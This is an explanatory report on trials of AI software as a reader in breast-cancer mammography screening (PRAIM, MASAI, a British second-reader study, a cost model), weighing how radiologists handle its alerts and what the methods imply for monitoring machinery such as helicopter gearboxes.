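Germany's PRAIM study was more than four times as large as MASAI, with 461,818 women at 12 sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations in which at least one of the two radiologists used the software with those in which neither did. The software tagged more than half of all examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alerted radiologists only if they had already judged the image clear.

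The radiologists chose when to use the software, sometimes after seeing its tag. Some used it to read the images tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because that program could enlarge all four views at once. Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust their analysis for these choices and for differences between pairs of readers.

| Per 1,000 women | With software | Without software |
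|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction reverses the result for recalls, so the claim that the software found more cancers without more recalls depends on the correction being right. Eisemann and colleagues checked it in several ways and got similar answers. Some of the paper's authors worked for Vara, which makes the software. PRAIM is most useful as evidence that MASAI's result is not limited to one country, one product or one make of X-ray machine. It had no results on interval cancers when it was published, so it cannot yet show how many cancers each group missed.

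The safety net found cancers that the radiologists using it had overlooked. They saw 2,233 of its alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156. Nobody knows how many of the women in the rejected cases had cancer, so Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow up these cases for two to three years.

### What happens to the alerts that readers overrule

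MASAI and PRAIM both compare readers using software with two readers working without it. Neither compares the combination with software alone, so they do not measure what the readers add. MASAI's figures do show that the readers dismissed many alerts. Their instructions were to recall the 655 women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of them. Automatic recall would have brought back about 400 more women. Judging the readers' decisions requires knowing how many of those 400 had cancer.

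A British study by Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old mammograms from 45,602 women whose health records covered the next 39 months. The researchers replaced the second reader's original decision with that of Google's software. At one centre, disagreements went to arbitration, and at the other, every proposed recall did. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers made the final decision on these cases.

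The study counted a cancer as present if doctors found it at that screening, at the next one three years later, or in between. This makes the hit rates look low, because some of the cancers may not have been visible on the first image.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and software |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Hit rate after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
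| False-alarm rate before arbitration | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| False-alarm rate after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |

The software gave the pair an advantage of almost ten percentage points in hit rate before arbitration, but only about one point afterwards. In the software group, the arbitrators removed about 3,860 false alarms and 117 correct recalls, or 33 false alarms for each cancer they dismissed. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much those patients would have benefited from earlier treatment.

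Arbitrators overruled the software's recommendation to recall 93 women who had cancer. Eighty of these cancers were found only later, between screenings or at the next one. But in 36 of the 84 women for whom experts had marked the cancer's position, the software had pointed to the wrong place. An arbitrator who looked there and saw healthy tissue had good grounds for dismissing the alert.

Extra evidence did not always help the arbitrators either. They had earlier mammograms for about 70 of the 93 women, and said these had changed their decision in roughly two-thirds of those cases. Analysts in the wind-turbine test similarly dismissed signs of a damaged bearing because older data looked the same.

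The arbitrators knew that the images were old and that their decisions could not affect a patient, so they may have been more or less careful than they would be in a clinic. The software also shifted some of the work from reading to arbitration. Readings fell by 46%, after allowing for images that the software could not handle, but arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other.

### Taking readers away

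In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and the software judged the same mammograms, so researchers could compare several combinations on the same women. According to the review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, one radiologist and the software found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, used the study's accuracy figures to simulate British screening, including a version in which the software replaced both readers. The table gives their estimates for 100,000 women invited from age 50.

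| Who reads the mammogram | Cancers found at screening | Deaths from breast cancer | Cost per woman, compared with two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,621 | 1,545 | – |
| Software alone | 4,698 | 1,535 | £160 less |
| One radiologist and software | 4,840 | 1,506 | £31 less |
| Two radiologists and software | 4,860 | 1,491 | £73 more |

In this model, adding one radiologist to the software prevents 29 deaths and costs about £128 more per woman. Hill and Roadevin conclude that software alone is the most cost-effective choice, but almost entirely because it saves money. Their estimate of its effect on health is too uncertain to rule out harm.

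"Software alone" is also misleading if it suggests that nobody checked the alerts. Hernström and colleagues explain that, in the Swedish study, two radiologists met to review cases above the software's threshold. The accuracy figures therefore probably describe the software followed by human confirmation.

PRAIM offers some evidence on the effect of leaving unflagged images unread. Among the 154,891 images that the software tagged as normal in its group, radiologists found 20 cancers and recalled 1,885 women who did not have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving such images unread would have cut the recall rate to 15% below the control group's and reduced the increase in cancers found, relative to the control group, from 17.6% to 16.7%.

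This calculation counts only cancers that somebody found, and the tag may have made radiologists less attentive. They spent a median of 16 seconds on normal-tagged images and 30 seconds on images without a tag or alert. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 normal-tagged images in the software group, compared with 0.23 in the control group. The difference is based on only 45 cancers, and the groups were not randomly assigned, so it is a reason for concern but not a reliable estimate of the effect.

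NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a British trial that began recruiting in late 2026. The trial plans to include nearly 700,000 women and will test whether most images need only one specialist. A specialist will still see every scan, so the trial will not settle whether AI can read scans alone.

### What carries over to machinery

Using a risk score to decide how many people check an item should work for weld X-rays, where inspectors already read every image. MASAI provides weaker support for helicopter monitoring, where nobody routinely looks at vibration data that triggers no alert, because the trial removed the second reading for low scores but always kept the first. An operator that borrows the method should check the thresholds after installation, because MASAI's software was set up to give about 10% of examinations a score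 of 10, but only 7.2% received one.

Operators could also copy the follow-up by counting every fault that came to light within a fixed period after monitoring had cleared a part, including those that mechanics found by chance or at overhaul. They would need a record that tracks each part between aircraft and workshops, as a cancer registry tracks patients between clinics. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to collect 175 interval cancers. If monitoring missed one fault in every 10,000 parts it cleared, an equally precise trial would need about 1.75 million parts. Even then, a margin that allowed 20% more misses would probably be unacceptable for a fault that can bring down a helicopter.

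A more sensitive test can find missed cases sooner. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on a trial in women who had clear mammograms but whom software rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. An operator could likewise open the unflagged gearboxes with the highest scores. This should find more faults per inspection than a random sample would, but the operator would learn little about faults in low-scoring gearboxes.

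Other conditions of these trials are harder to reproduce in machinery monitoring. Vara trained its software on more than two million images, including over 200,000 on which radiologists had outlined findings, while a helicopter study may have only two faults to learn from. MASAI used one manufacturer's X-ray machines and a standard set of views, whereas a gearbox's vibration changes with load, sensor position and the last repair.

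The readers also had far more practice than most maintenance reviewers, who may wait years to see one cracked gear. Eleven of MASAI's 16 radiologists read over 5,000 mammograms a year, enough to include about 25 detectable cancers, and they learned from further tests whether their recalls were right.

Maintenance has one advantage over breast screening in that an operator can take a machine apart. The operator could randomly send half of its alerts to a reviewer and the other half straight to inspection, and also inspect the parts whose alerts the reviewer dismissed. This would measure how many false alarms the reviewer removes and how many real faults the reviewer misses, but the operator would have to inspect every flagged part throughout the trial.
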